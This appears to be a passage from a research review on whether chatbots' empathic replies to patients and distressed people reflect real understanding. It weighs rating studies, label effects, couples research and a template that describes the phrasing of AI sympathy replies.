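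Only two of the 15 studies had clinicians reply to their own patients with access to their records. The chatbot's advantage was 0.48 in one, about half the average, and −0.99 in the other, meaning the clinicians were rated higher. Two studies are too few to settle much, and the dermatologists were compared with GPT-3.5. Still, these clinicians had the best chance of knowing something about the patient that wasn't in the message.

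The reviewers rated the risk of bias as moderate in nine studies and serious in six. Seven studies used questions that researchers had selected, and four relied on Reddit. In two studies, a human expert checked the AI's replies and blocked unsafe ones, so raters were not judging the chatbot alone. Fourteen of the 15 studies used an unvalidated measure of empathy, usually a single question written for the study.

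The exception was the neurology study, which used an established ten-item questionnaire about how a clinician relates to a patient. It also found the smallest advantage for AI among the pooled studies, 1.38 points on a scale from 10 to 50. The better questionnaire may have narrowed the gap, but the neurologists answered only four questions in the study and may have answered them unusually well.

None of the raters in the 15 studies had written the messages that the replies answered. Some studies used "patient proxies", such as people with the same disease. A proxy may know what multiple sclerosis is like, but doesn't know what the person who wrote the message was feeling.

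A second review, *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication* (Richter, Buszello and colleagues, July 2026), included ten studies and pooled four of them, finding a difference of 1.02. This is not independent confirmation, because three of the four were also in the earlier meta-analysis by Howcroft and colleagues. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the differences Howcroft and colleagues calculated for those three studies, which were 1.44, 0.80 and 0.15. Richter and colleagues describe the fourth study as showing essentially no difference. Counting the fourth as zero, a simple average is about 0.6.

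### What the raters were asked

The question raters answered determines whether a reply that misread the patient could score well. In *Doctor ChatGPT, Can You Help Me?*, Armbruster, Bussmann and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT with the German specialists and asked, "How empathetic or friendly is the response?" A reply can be friendly even when it is completely mistaken, so the warm reply to the laid-off user in the invented case would do well on this question even if she felt no grief.

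In the study of reception nurses, raters scored "consideration for the patient's perspective" on a scale from "detached tone" to "strongly connects". The criterion sounds more like understanding, but a rater who followed the labels would have been scoring tone. A reply based on a misreading of the patient could also score high, as long as it didn't sound detached.

A study of questions about lupus came closer to measuring understanding by having raters judge "how well the answer conveys understanding and care for patient concerns". If a patient writes that she is afraid of losing her job and the reply discusses her fear of needles, most raters will notice and mark it down. When the patient only hints at a concern, the raters have to guess, and a reply that makes the same wrong guess will seem understanding to them. The item also combines understanding and care in one score, so a caring reply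 that shows middling understanding could get the same score as an understanding reply that shows middling care.

Patients who post medical questions are often worried, and many say so. If a chatbot's replies all describe the patient's anxiety as understandable, they will usually be right. But this takes only normative accuracy, meaning accuracy about how patients typically feel, which raters can easily mistake for an understanding of the individual.

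Raters also can't penalise mistakes they can't spot. In the German study, physicians judged a small number of ChatGPT's answers to be potentially harmful, though the human specialists had given more harmful advice. Richter and colleagues report that patients rated even ChatGPT's flawed answers highly. The patients lacked the medical knowledge to spot the flaws. An onlooker who doesn't know what the target felt has much the same problem when a reply misreads the feeling.

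Two teams asked about understanding separately from other qualities. *User evaluation of AI- and human-generated responses in digital health communication* (Schulz, Adämmer and colleagues, August 2026) reports how 224 people in Germany rated one reply from a physiotherapist and one from GPT-4. About 78% rated GPT-4's reply as more empathetic, and 68% thought it showed more understanding of the patient's "concerns and fears".

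Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of message. They wrote ten short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences and collected replies from GPT-4 and from five volunteers at a Toronto crisis line. In their last experiment, 58 people rated the replies on three aspects of responsiveness:

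| Aspect | GPT-4 | Crisis responders | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.23 | 2.99 | 0.51 |
| Validating | 3.54 | 3.24 | 0.59 |
| Caring | 3.24 | 2.69 | 1.02 |

The chatbot's lead over clinicians was twice as large in ratings of caring as in ratings of understanding. If raters answer a single question about "empathy" or "compassion" largely by how caring a reply seems, their answers may exaggerate how much better a chatbot seems to understand people.

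Even the understanding score is an impression. Its items covered whether a reply paraphrased the experience, asked more about it and expressed understanding. A chatbot can do all three while misunderstanding the experience. Nobody could have checked for this in the study, because the researchers had made up the accounts and there was no real person whose own report could be compared with the replies.

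The 556 participants across the four experiments consistently rated GPT-4's replies as more compassionate than human replies. In the third experiment, GPT-4's replies averaged 4.08 out of 5 and the crisis responders' replies averaged 3.47. GPT-4's advantage was larger for replies about bad experiences than good ones. It shrank, but did not disappear, when readers knew which replies came from AI.

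### The same replies with new readers

Ayers and colleagues had rated the replies themselves. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, randomly selected 65 of the 195 questions and recruited people online to rate the replies. The 1,454 participants who passed the researchers' checks each read one question and one reply, and rated the reply while imagining that they were the patient.

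The researchers varied the actual author and the stated author independently, so some people read a physician's reply labelled as a chatbot's and others the reverse. Chatbot replies averaged 3.65 for empathy when readers thought a physician had written them and 3.30 when they thought a chatbot had. Physicians' replies averaged 2.58 when attributed to a physician and 2.33 when attributed to a chatbot. The actual author changed the ratings by about one point, and the label by about 0.3. The *source label effect* is the change in a rating when readers are told that an AI or a human wrote the reply, and it matters more when the reader is the person seeking support.

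The original gap is unlikely to have been due to the coauthors' enthusiasm for chatbots, because ordinary readers saw it too, even when the label was wrong.

Eleven research assistants who didn't know about the chatbot also coded the wording of every reply on 13 features, from 1 (not present) to 3 (very present). The features with the largest differences were not the most obviously sympathetic ones:

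| Feature | Chatbot | Physicians | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seems hurried or rushed | 1.11 | 2.42 | −1.82 |
| Personalised or active listening | 2.41 | 1.56 | 1.57 |
| Collaborative language | 2.37 | 1.42 | 1.56 |
| Validation or concern | 1.81 | 1.19 | 0.79 |
| Reassurance | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.44 |

The coders saw more signs in the chatbot's replies that it was responding to the particular patient. This result for personalised listening counts against the view that chatbots only add comforting phrases to generic advice. Ruben and colleagues give "You mentioned that this has been going on for several months" as an example of active listening. To write a sentence like that, the writer has to pick a relevant detail out of the message but doesn't have to infer anything the patient left unsaid, so it is evidence of attention to the text more than of empathic accuracy.

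The researchers left out replies that asked the patient for more information, because these implied that the conversation had continued. Only 12 of the original 195 did so, too few to change the averages much. But asking was the only method that improved people's accuracy in the experiments by Eyal, Steffel and Epley, and the exclusion meant that no reply could be rated higher for it.

It is also unclear which of the coded features made readers see empathy. The researchers grouped features that tended to occur together, and personalised listening fell into the same group as validation, reassurance and praise. Replies with more of these features got higher empathy ratings, but readers could have been responding to the listening, the comfort or both.

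The paper prints one pair of replies that shows why the difference matters. A 28-year-old whose cardiologist suspected a narrowed aorta said three times that they were freaking out. They had read that people who don't get it treated in infancy live to 35 on average. The chatbot called the anxiety understandable, described the condition and its treatment, and suggested talking to a mental health professional, but it never mentioned the figure of 35. The physician explained that the figure was for people who never get treated, wrote "YOU are not a statistic", and promised that the patient would not suddenly drop dead.

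Both replies recognise the patient's obvious fear, but only the physician's addresses what the patient said had caused it. The physician's reply was unusually long and careful for the forum, so it is weak evidence about physicians in general. Still, a rater who was counting kind phrases could easily miss that the physician understood the message better.

### Length, effort and pay

Length is the most obvious alternative explanation for the chatbots' high scores. In the Ayers study, physicians' replies averaged 52 words and ChatGPT's averaged 211. The researchers acknowledged that raters might have mistaken length for empathy, so they repeated the comparison using only the longer physician replies. Raters preferred ChatGPT 79% of the time overall, 71% when the physician's reply was above the median length, and 62% when it was among the longest quarter. ChatGPT's empathy ratings remained significantly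 higher.

This check could not make the lengths equal, because the longest quarter of the physicians' replies began at about 62 words, while three-quarters of the chatbot's replies had at least 168. The preference for the chatbot was still falling when the researchers ran out of longer physician replies, and nobody knows what it would have been if both replies had been 200 words long.

A more direct way to test the effect of length is to have the chatbot write less. In one study in the Howcroft review, ChatGPT gave full and brief answers to questions about breast reconstruction. Medical students rated the full answers as significantly more empathic than those from surgeons and their colleagues, but the difference was not significant for the brief answers. The estimates were imprecise, so the brief answers may still have had a smaller advantage, but this is decent evidence that length contributes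 to ChatGPT's higher ratings.

In the physiotherapy study, the physiotherapist wrote about 55 words of general advice, while ChatGPT wrote about 290, with numbered sections and detailed exercises. Every participant saw the physiotherapist's reply first, and about 87% judged the length of ChatGPT's reply more appropriate. Because the study used only one pair of replies, we can't tell from the ratings whether participants were reacting to the empathy, the length, the exercises, the layout or the order.

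Longer replies don't always do better. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, which compared replies to real medication questions, physicians outperformed ChatGPT with a median reply of 77 words to the chatbot's 186. Length is also more than a confound to control for, since it takes words to paraphrase someone's problem or respond to a second worry. A longer reply has more chances to mention the right feeling, but also more chances to mention a wrong one, and a rater asked only about empathy has little reason to mark it down for the wrong ones.

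Time pressure may explain why the physicians wrote so little. The largest difference Ruben and colleagues' coders found was in how hurried the replies seemed. But the crisis responders were writing for a study, presumably without callers waiting, and still scored lower than GPT-4. Ovsyannikova and colleagues suggest that fatigue and competing demands can wear down professionals' empathy. If that were the main reason for the lower scores, people without those jobs should have scored higher than the responders. The study also included replies from five members of the public, whom a panel had picked from ten as the most compassionate writers. Readers rated these replies about the same as the responders' and lower than GPT-4's.

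The crisis responders weren't at their best either. They train to help people over the telephone, where they can ask questions and use their voices. When asked for one written paragraph, they couldn't use most of the skills they have practised.

A third possibility is that the physicians made little effort because they were unpaid. Ruben and colleagues say that anonymous answers to strangers on a forum probably don't represent how the same physicians would treat their own patients, which is a good reason not to conclude from the Reddit studies that doctors lack empathy. Low effort can't be the whole explanation, though, since the largest difference in the Howcroft review came from patient relations officers, whose job is to answer complaints. A September 2026 notice from CAPC, *AI vs. Physician-Generated Empathic Statements in Cancer*, reports that people with cancer preferred AI-written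 empathic statements to those of palliative care physicians, who work with seriously ill people every day. It mentions positive language as a possible reason.

Raters in some of the studies may have been able to tell which replies came from a chatbot, even though the author's identity was hidden. In the medication study, three raters with different levels of expertise recognised the chatbot's replies in at least 69 of 70 cases. If raters elsewhere could do the same, many "blind" ratings partly reflect what raters believed about the author. But readers in the Ruben study gave lower ratings when they thought a chatbot was the author, so failed blinding would be more likely to hide part of the chatbots' advantage than to create it, unless the raters favoured AI.

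Length and effort together probably explain a substantial part of the gap, though no study has measured how much. Even so, when people read a single written reply, they usually find a chatbot's more empathic than the one a clinician actually sent. This holds for doctors, patients and members of the public, whether or not the replies are labelled. A clinic that wants its messages to sound less curt could reasonably act on this finding even if clinicians could write better replies with more time, because patients receive the hurried ones.

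The finding also holds for newer models. *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)* compared GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with Reddit replies tagged as coming from physicians. Assessors gave the physicians more negative ratings in nine of ten areas, including empathy. Ratings also differed between the two chatbots, with assessors significantly less likely to call GPT-5's replies empathetic than Gemini's.

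### Beyond a single reply

A one-off reply suits a chatbot, which can produce a complete and polished answer at once, while a clinician would often begin with a question. *Therapy as an NLP Task* (2024) cites research in which models outperform counsellors at writing a single empathetic response, but notes that the models' behaviour over a whole session has been studied much less.

The few results from longer exchanges are less favourable to chatbots. The study that Richter and colleagues describe as showing no difference concerned inflammatory bowel disease, and ChatGPT averaged 3.98 for empathy and the specialists 3.95. On excerpts from consultations with several turns, raters found ChatGPT less empathetic than the physicians. According to Richter and colleagues, the researchers who ran that study suggest that ChatGPT might not pick up emotional cues from one turn to the next. Psychiatric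 News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) reports that a psychiatrist consistently scored better than ChatGPT at delivering text-based cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a structured treatment that helps people recognise and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. Because the comparison included only one psychiatrist, the result may reflect that person's ability as much as the ability of therapists in general.

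The most detailed evidence comes from Herbener, Zachariae and colleagues, in *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*. They gave 65 university students with mild to moderate distress a 30-minute CBT session with a chatbot. A second model monitored the time and the conversation, and prompted the chatbot when it was time to move to the next phase. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that the students and the chatbot exchanged 49 messages on average. Graduate students then scored the transcripts on the Cognitive Therapy Scale, a standard measure of therapists' skill, scored out of 66.

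The chatbot's adjusted average was 38.1, slightly below the competence threshold of 40. It scored at least 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Human therapists in 18 earlier studies averaged 40.3. In the six best of those studies, the therapists' scores did not differ significantly from the chatbot's.

The overall score combines opposite results on two kinds of skill. The chatbot did better than the human therapists at general skills, such as communicating empathy and validating feelings, but worse at skills specific to CBT, including identifying a person's key beliefs, guiding them to their own insights and adapting techniques to the individual. In a rating of single replies, only the general skills would have had much chance to show.

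The comparison with humans is indirect. The therapists' scores came from other studies with other clients, and the scale was originally designed to score recordings, not text. The raters also knew they were scoring a chatbot. Herbener warned, in comments to Dolan, that equal scores would not mean a chatbot and a human were equally effective. Therapists sometimes need to challenge a client's beliefs, but chatbots tend to affirm users too readily, and a measure of therapists' skill may not be designed to detect this.

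A chatbot could understand exactly what a student feared about giving a presentation and still adapt poorly by choosing the wrong exercise. The chatbot's difficulty in identifying key beliefs is closer to a failure of understanding, because it means missing something about how the student thinks. Here too, though, the raters were onlookers with a transcript, so they couldn't mark the chatbot down for missing a belief that they hadn't noticed either.

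## Reports from the people who receive the replies

The person who wrote a message can notice mistakes that onlookers can't. When the laid-off user in the invented case reads that she must be grieving, she can compare this with what she felt. Her report of *feeling heard*, meaning that she felt understood, validated and valued, could therefore reflect how accurate the reply was. If such reports reliably reflected accuracy, researchers could measure empathic accuracy with a short questionnaire.

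But she may also feel heard for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. A reply might tell her that whatever she is feeling is all right. That may be just what she hoped to read, and it can't misidentify her feeling because it doesn't name one. Or she may be touched that somebody wrote three careful paragraphs, even if they are about a grief she doesn't have. The length of a reply can also be enough to give an impression of care.

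The classic example is ELIZA, a 1966 program that turned users' own words into questions, in the style of a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, later reported that users treated it as though it had insight and concern, although it had no representation of them. Riehm (2026), in *The Interpersonal ELIZA Effect*, cautions that this is Weizenbaum's recollection, not an observational record.

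Riehm's paper presents a theory without data, but it usefully distinguishes *felt understanding* from *demonstrated understanding*. Demonstrated understanding consists of what a responder has said about a person that the person could check. "You're ashamed of being relieved" qualifies because the laid-off user could say that it is false, whereas "You are someone who needs honesty" barely qualifies because almost anyone would accept it.

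### The same kind of reply under two labels

Researchers can test whether something other than accuracy affects recipients' reports by changing what recipients believe about a reply without changing how it was written. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, which covers nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies. The researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply and others that an AI had.

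In the first study, participants were told that their partner was either an AI or another participant. They then described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The model was instructed to respond to that experience and to express understanding, shared feeling and care. People who thought a human had replied rated the reply as more empathic than people who thought an AI had, with a standardised mean difference of 0.34. Rubin and colleagues found the same effect with shorter and longer replies, different delays and different language models.

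Labelling a reply as AI-written lowered ratings of shared feeling and caring most, and ratings of understanding least. In one set of studies, Rubin and colleagues had the model write replies that emphasised only one of the three. The Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?* reports that participants rated the "understanding" replies almost the same under either label, but rated the other two kinds as more empathic when they thought a human had written them. People seem more willing to believe that a machine understands their situation than that it shares their feelings or cares about them.

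Zhao (2025) found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, which repeated the first study with 272 people and a newer model. The overall difference was 0.47. The label's effect on ratings of understanding was not statistically significant, while its effects on the other two ratings were larger and significant. Rubin and colleagues found this pattern in their second study but not their first, so the evidence that the label affects ratings of understanding less is good but not uniform.

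The label can't change how accurate a reply is. Each participant received a different reply, but the same model wrote all of them under the same instructions, and the labels were assigned at random. The two groups' replies should therefore have been equally accurate on average, so if one group felt less understood, something other than accuracy must have caused the difference.

This assumes that people write the same things to an AI as to a person. Participants learned who their partner supposedly was before they described their experience, so they could have told an AI less and given it less to respond to. In *Judged by Humans, Comforted by Machines*, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) counted the words for negative emotion, anxiety, anger and sadness in people's messages in two later experiments with a similar order of events. They found no significant differences between the groups. Word counts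 can't show what people left out, but this result makes a large difference in disclosure less likely.

Recipients' reports may still be useful evidence of accuracy despite a label effect. If the AI label lowered every rating by half a point, the more accurate replies could still get higher ratings than others with the same label. But researchers couldn't use the raw ratings to compare the accuracy of replies labelled "human" with that of replies labelled "AI". The label affected ratings of understanding least, so the evidence that it distorts ratings is strongest for general ratings of empathy and weaker for questions about understanding alone.

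Zhao's replication excluded eight participants whose replies had not responded to their experience. One of them gave "Asking about natal charts" as an emotional experience, and the model explained what natal charts are. Excluding these participants was sensible in a study of labels, but it removed the plainest misunderstandings, so the remaining ratings can't show how much lower recipients rate such replies.

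### Choosing a human and rating the AI higher

When people can choose between a human and an AI, most prefer the human. Some of Rubin and colleagues' participants chose to wait for a human who would read about their experience but not reply, so they can't have been hoping for an accurate reply.

*People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes four experiments on this preference. In the first three, participants imagined themselves in a series of situations, such as arriving to visit their father and learning that he had died in his sleep. For each situation, they picked a card from a deck labelled "HUMAN" or one labelled "AI", then read a reply that actually came from that source. In the fourth, participants wrote about six situations from their own lives and chose a source for each. Hours later, those who had chosen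 each source at least once received two replies, one to a situation for which they had chosen a human and one to a situation for which they had chosen AI.

| Study | Who wrote the human replies | Chose a human | AI's lead in ratings (points out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | Student research assistants | 57.8% | 0.84 |
| 3 | Crisis responders and selected members of the public | 62.1% | 0.21 |
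| 4 | Other online participants | 58.4% | 0.26 |

AI's lead in the first study is in a combined rating of the reply's quality, and its leads in the other three are in "feeling heard". The lead was much smaller in the third study, whose human replies came from the same collection that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had used. Only the fourth study had real targets, since a participant who imagines losing a father isn't reporting on a loss of their own. Its comparison isn't exact, though, because people may have chosen humans for different sorts of trouble than they chose AI for. Yin, Jia and Wakslak had earlier found the same advantage for AI when they assigned people to a source.

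Wenger and colleagues based their "feeling heard" score on three statements: that the reply made the participant feel comforted, cared for and validated. None of them mentions being understood. Other researchers use "feeling heard" to include felt understanding, but assuming that this score measures it because the name is the same would be another example of the jingle fallacy.

Perceived effort was closely related to how heard people felt. In the second study, participants rated the effort behind each reply from 1 to 5, and each extra point went with a rise of 0.91 in feeling heard. Perceived effort accounted for about half of the variation in each person's ratings of feeling heard. The relationship was about as strong in the fourth study, where people read replies about their own lives.

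The same person gave both ratings after reading the same reply, so this result could mean that effort made people feel heard, or that people who felt comforted concluded that the writer had tried hard. Length is an obvious cue to effort, but the main analyses don't separate its influence from that of the content.

Participants also thought that more effort had gone into the AI replies, which is odd because a chatbot doesn't get tired or give up free time. In Penn State's *Q&A* (2026), Wenger says it is unclear whether people perceived effort or answered as if the AI were human. In the second and third studies, the link between perceived effort and feeling heard was stronger for human replies. This fits the psychologist Anat Perry's argument that human empathy is valuable partly because it takes time and effort, which shows recipients that they matter.

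If Perry is right, people's choices and ratings contradict each other less than they seem to. People may rate the words they have read, but choose a source according to who they want to have thought about them. Neither the ratings nor the choices are direct evidence of which source understood them better. The human writers were also strangers. Cameron says in the same interview that people might accept a less empathic reply from someone who knows them well. A friend may also know things that the message leaves out.

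### Less fear of being judged

An AI label can help as well as hurt. The laid-off user hasn't told her husband that she slept well, and she might find it easier to tell an AI because she doesn't expect it to think less of her.

Raveendhran and Foulk tested this idea in a series of experiments. In the first, 600 people imagined working in a university bookshop and heard a recording of their supervisor being rude to them for arriving late. They wrote about it to a supporter, then listened to a recorded message of support. Everyone heard the same message, but some believed it came from a colleague and others believed it came from an AI.

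Those in the AI group reported less anxiety and stress, and worried less about what the supporter thought of them, scoring 3.00 out of 5 against 3.45. In a second experiment with 1,099 people, the AI again caused less worry than a colleague or a stranger from a support hotline, so the effect wasn't just embarrassment in front of someone familiar. Every participant heard the same recording, so a more accurate message can't explain any of these differences.

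In a third experiment, people had a real conversation with either GPT-3.5 or another person, with one message each way. People again worried less about being judged by the AI, but their mood, anxiety and stress were no better overall. Less fear of judgment may have helped a little while other features of the replies offset the benefit, or the benefit may have been too small to detect.

The next two experiments seem to contradict Rubin and colleagues. All participants talked with the same GPT-4o chatbot, but some believed they were talking to a trained hotline worker. Participants who knew it was an AI reported that its empathy exceeded their expectations by a wider margin than those who thought it was human. In the second experiment, they also rated the support as more effective, with a standardised mean difference of 0.33.

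The question partly explains this result because it asked about empathy relative to expectations. Before the conversation in the first of the two experiments, participants had rated AI's capacity for empathy at 2.77 out of 7 and humans' at 6.18. Because they expected so much less of AI, someone could say that it exceeded expectations by more and still find the human more empathic.

That doesn't explain the higher ratings for effectiveness, but those questions were about whether people could count on "this form of support" after negative encounters in general. Participants also thought the AI was more likely to be able to help them with other issues in the future, and felt freer to express negative emotions to it. They may have been rating how useful it would be to have such a supporter, whereas Rubin and colleagues asked how empathic a particular reply was. Some participants may also have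 doubted that the "hotline worker" was human. In the Rubin studies, people who suspected that AI had helped with a supposedly human reply rated it lower, though Zhao's smaller replication found no significant effect of this kind.

The AI label can make a reply seem less caring while making the recipient less afraid, and its effect on the scores depends on which of these a questionnaire measures. Researchers therefore can't correct for the label by adding a fixed amount to the AI's scores.

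### Feeling understood and being understood

A more direct test of whether felt understanding tracks accuracy is to measure both in the same conversation. Hinnekens did this with 152 couples in *I think you understand me*. Each couple discussed a real source of conflict for 11 minutes, and then each partner answered five questions about how well the other had understood them. Both partners then took Ickes's test on a recording of the discussion, with the recording paused every 90 seconds.

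Hinnekens found no significant relationship between how understood people felt and how accurately their partners had read them. If accuracy had been what made people feel understood, those with more accurate partners should have felt more understood. On average, people reported feeling understood "quite a bit", while their partners' guesses earned only about a fifth of the available points. But these figures aren't on a common scale, and a husband can understand why his wife is angry without guessing her thought at a particular moment.

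Feeling understood had much closer links with the participant's other impressions:

- People who felt understood tended to think that they had understood their partner too. The correlation was 0.75 in one sex and 0.77 in the other.
- People who felt understood also tended to report a better relationship, with correlations of 0.41 and 0.53. Partners' accuracy did not predict the quality of the relationship.

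Hinnekens suggests that people may base their answers on how understood they generally feel in the relationship, and then notice nods and murmurs of "I see" that confirm it. A partner who has completely misunderstood can still nod. Riehm describes a related explanation, that people who are responsive to their partner assume their partner is responsive to them, which would fit the high correlation between understanding and feeling understood.

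The lack of a significant link isn't strong evidence that none exists. Hinnekens split accuracy into six scores, for positive, neutral and negative thoughts and feelings. With a stop every 90 seconds in an 11-minute conversation, each score would have rested on only two or three guesses on average. Scores that noisy could easily hide a modest relationship. One of the five questions also asked whether the partner had made an *effort* to understand, so the questionnaire mixed effort with success.

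Other studies of couples have had similar results, though. Pollmann and Finkenauer (2009), in *Investigating the role of two types of understanding in relationship well-being*, followed 199 newlywed couples and found that the feeling of mutual understanding was independent of how much partners accurately knew about each other. Happier relationships went with the feeling rather than the knowledge. Cohen, Schulz and colleagues (2012), in *Eye of the beholder*, found that seeing a partner as trying to be empathic was linked to relationship satisfaction in a way that the partner's accuracy did not explain. This is similar to the link between effort and feeling heard in Wenger and colleagues' work, and these couples had known each other for much longer than one message.

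There is also evidence that feeling understood and being understood can go together. *Understanding the Links Between Perceiving Gratitude and Romantic Relationship Satisfaction* cites research in which people felt more understood by partners who saw their attributes more accurately, though it notes contrary findings. Knowing that a partner is shy or ambitious differs from reading a passing thought, and people have years to show their partners that they know such things. *Messenger-based assessment of empathic accuracy in couples' smartphone communication* describes the associations between feeling understood and actual accuracy as "heterogeneous", which also fits the results as a whole.

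Feeling understood differs from feeling cared for. *On Creating Deeper Relationship Bonds*, which covers friendships as well as romantic relationships, defines the first as sensing that someone knows important things about you, and the second as sensing that they are concerned and try to be supportive. The two feelings usually occur together, so a person who has just received a kind reply may find them hard to separate in a questionnaire. Asking about both would at least show when people feel one without the other, which Wenger and colleagues' score can't do.

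The couples studies may underestimate how well recipients can judge a written reply. In Hinnekens's study, partners typed their guesses in private after the conversation, when the other person had already said how understood they felt, so even an accurate guess could not have made that person feel understood. A chatbot that writes "you're ashamed of being relieved" shows its guess to the one person who can check it. Recipients of specific replies may therefore judge accuracy better than spouses do, but a reply that avoids specific guesses gives them almost nothing to check.

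## What the words of the replies show

To find out what chatbots' replies contain, researchers have gone through the text and marked what each phrase is there for.

The coders in the Ruben study gave each reply an overall mark for features such as validation. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, labelled individual phrases instead, which also let them study the order in which the phrases come. They compared 3,265 replies from six language models with 1,290 from people, all answering Reddit posts. Their labels cover ten "tactics", seven of which have a letter here because they appear in a pattern described below:

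| Tactic | What the phrase does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression (X) | Gives the writer's own reaction | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Validation (V) | Affirms or normalises the person's feelings | "You're not overreacting" |
| Empowerment (E) | Praises the person's strength or worth | "You are going to get through this" |
| Paraphrasing (P) | Restates or interprets what the person said | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
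| Reappraisal (R) | Suggests another way to see the situation | "that was out of your control" |
| Information (I) | Gives facts or resources | "Flying is the safest form of travel" |
| Advice (A) | Suggests something to do | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
| Self-disclosure | Shares the writer's own experience | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Assistance | Offers the writer's own help | "Can I do anything to help?" |
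| Questioning | Asks about the person's feelings or situation | "How are you feeling?" |

In the first of two studies, 27 people with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies to 101 posts, and three models answered each post once. Human coders labelled the phrases. The second study used 1,000 posts and three newer models. Its human replies were the top-voted Reddit comments of at least 100 words, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the phrases. When the researchers tested Claude on the first study's replies, its labels matched the human coders' with an average F1 score of 0.70 (F1 combines precision and recall), but the score for validation was only 0.59, so the second study's validation rates are rough.

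In the first study, onlookers who didn't know who had written the replies rated the models' empathy at 4.14 to 4.20 out of 5 and the people's at 3.71. Length can't explain this gap, because the people averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo, while Llama 3.1 averaged 147 and Qwen 2.5 averaged 166. The people were also paid. The gap was 0.37 to 0.45 standard deviations, smaller than in most comparisons with clinicians (the average in Howcroft and colleagues' review was 0.87). This is what one would expect if clinicians score lower partly because of haste and low effort.

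In the first study, paraphrasing appeared in 97% to 100% of the models' replies and 91% of the people's. Validation appeared in 90% to 96% of the models' replies. The newer models had similar rates of both, while the Reddit commenters had lower rates. Questions were rare in the models' replies, appearing in 10.9% of Llama 3.1's, 5.9% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 0.9% of Qwen 2.5's. People asked them more often. People also told stories about themselves, in 17% of the psychology graduates' replies and 68% of the Reddit comments, but none of the models' replies in the first study included such stories.

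A writer who rarely asks questions misses the best chance to find out what somebody feels. But the models had instructions to write a single reply of 100 to 150 words, and nobody would answer it, so they might ask more in a real conversation.

### A template for sympathy

The models also tended to use their tactics in the same order. Gueorguieva and colleagues describe that order with a regular expression, a notation programmers use to search for patterns in text. They turned each reply into a string of letters, one per tactic, and counted the same tactic twice in a row as one. The longest version of their template is:

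`X? [PV]+ [XE]? [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+ [VXER]+ [AIP]+`

A question mark means that the item is optional, brackets mean that any of the letters inside will do, and a plus sign means one or more of them in any order. GPT-4 Turbo's reply to someone who flew into rages over a video game, and had begun to harm themselves, shows how it works:

| Part of the template | What the reply contains |
|---|---|
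| `X?` | "I'm really sorry to hear that" |
| `[PV]+` | The player's rage and frustration, then "It's understandable to feel passionate" |
| `[XE]?` | "it's concerning that" |
| `[AIP]+` | "it's leading to such extreme reactions and self-harm" |
| `[VXER]+` | Praise for having recognised the problem |
| `[AIP]+` | Time limits, breathing exercises and physical activity, with reasons for each |
| `[VXER]+` | "it's just a game" |
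| `[AIP]+` | Talking to a friend or seeing a therapist |

The reply continues a little after that, so the template covers 80.8% of it. A shorter reply also counts as a match if the earlier parts of the template cover all of it.

| Who wrote the replies | Replies that match | Average share of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology graduates | 40.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83.2% | 84.8% |
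| Llama 3.1 | 85.1% | 89.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 90.1% | 92.1% |
| Reddit commenters | 6.4% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 68.9% | 87.7% |
| Llama 3.3 | 82.9% | 91.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 59.9% | 81.1% |

The researchers developed the template on the first study's replies, so the last four rows are a fairer test. The template still fits most of the models' replies there. It has no place for self-disclosure, which probably helps explain the low figure of 6.4% for Reddit. A commenter who began with "This happened to me too" could not match it. The psychology graduates, who seldom talked about themselves, matched it far more often, but the researchers also couldn't rule out that some of the graduates had used AI.

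### What a paraphrase proves

Paraphrasing looks like the tactic closest to understanding, and the models did it almost every time. But the coding guide's definition of paraphrasing covers several different things, including repeating what the person wrote ("You said you just left your job") and guessing at a feeling, possibly wrongly ("You must be terrified").

In the invented case of the laid-off user, the paraphrase label covers "you slept through the night for the first time in months", which a model could copy from her message. It also covers guesses about her feelings, such as "you must be grieving" from the warm reply and "you're ashamed of being relieved" from the plain one. A model could paraphrase in 100% of its replies by copying, guessing well or guessing badly, so the rate doesn't distinguish between them.

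The warm reply also fits the whole template. It expresses sorrow, calls the loss heartbreaking (validation), names grief and fear (paraphrasing), tells her to be gentle with herself (advice) and assures her that she deserves support (empowerment), which gives the sequence XVPAE. The plain reply consists of a single paraphrase (P), so it doesn't match.

A formulaic reply can still be accurate. Someone could write: "I'm so sorry this week has been so strange. It's understandable to feel relieved, and you seem ashamed of it. Be gentle with yourself. You deserve support." This fits the template just as well, and it correctly identifies the relief and shame that the warm reply missed. Gueorguieva and colleagues similarly reject the comparison with an automated voicemail message, because the models usually refer back to what the person said.

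Restating is also some evidence of understanding. People who post about their troubles often name their feelings, and a reply that repeats "anxious" to someone who wrote "anxious" is probably right. In Hodges and Kezer's data, guesses that stayed close to the target's words were more accurate. But a restatement can't show that the writer of the reply noticed a feeling the target left out, such as the laid-off user's relief.

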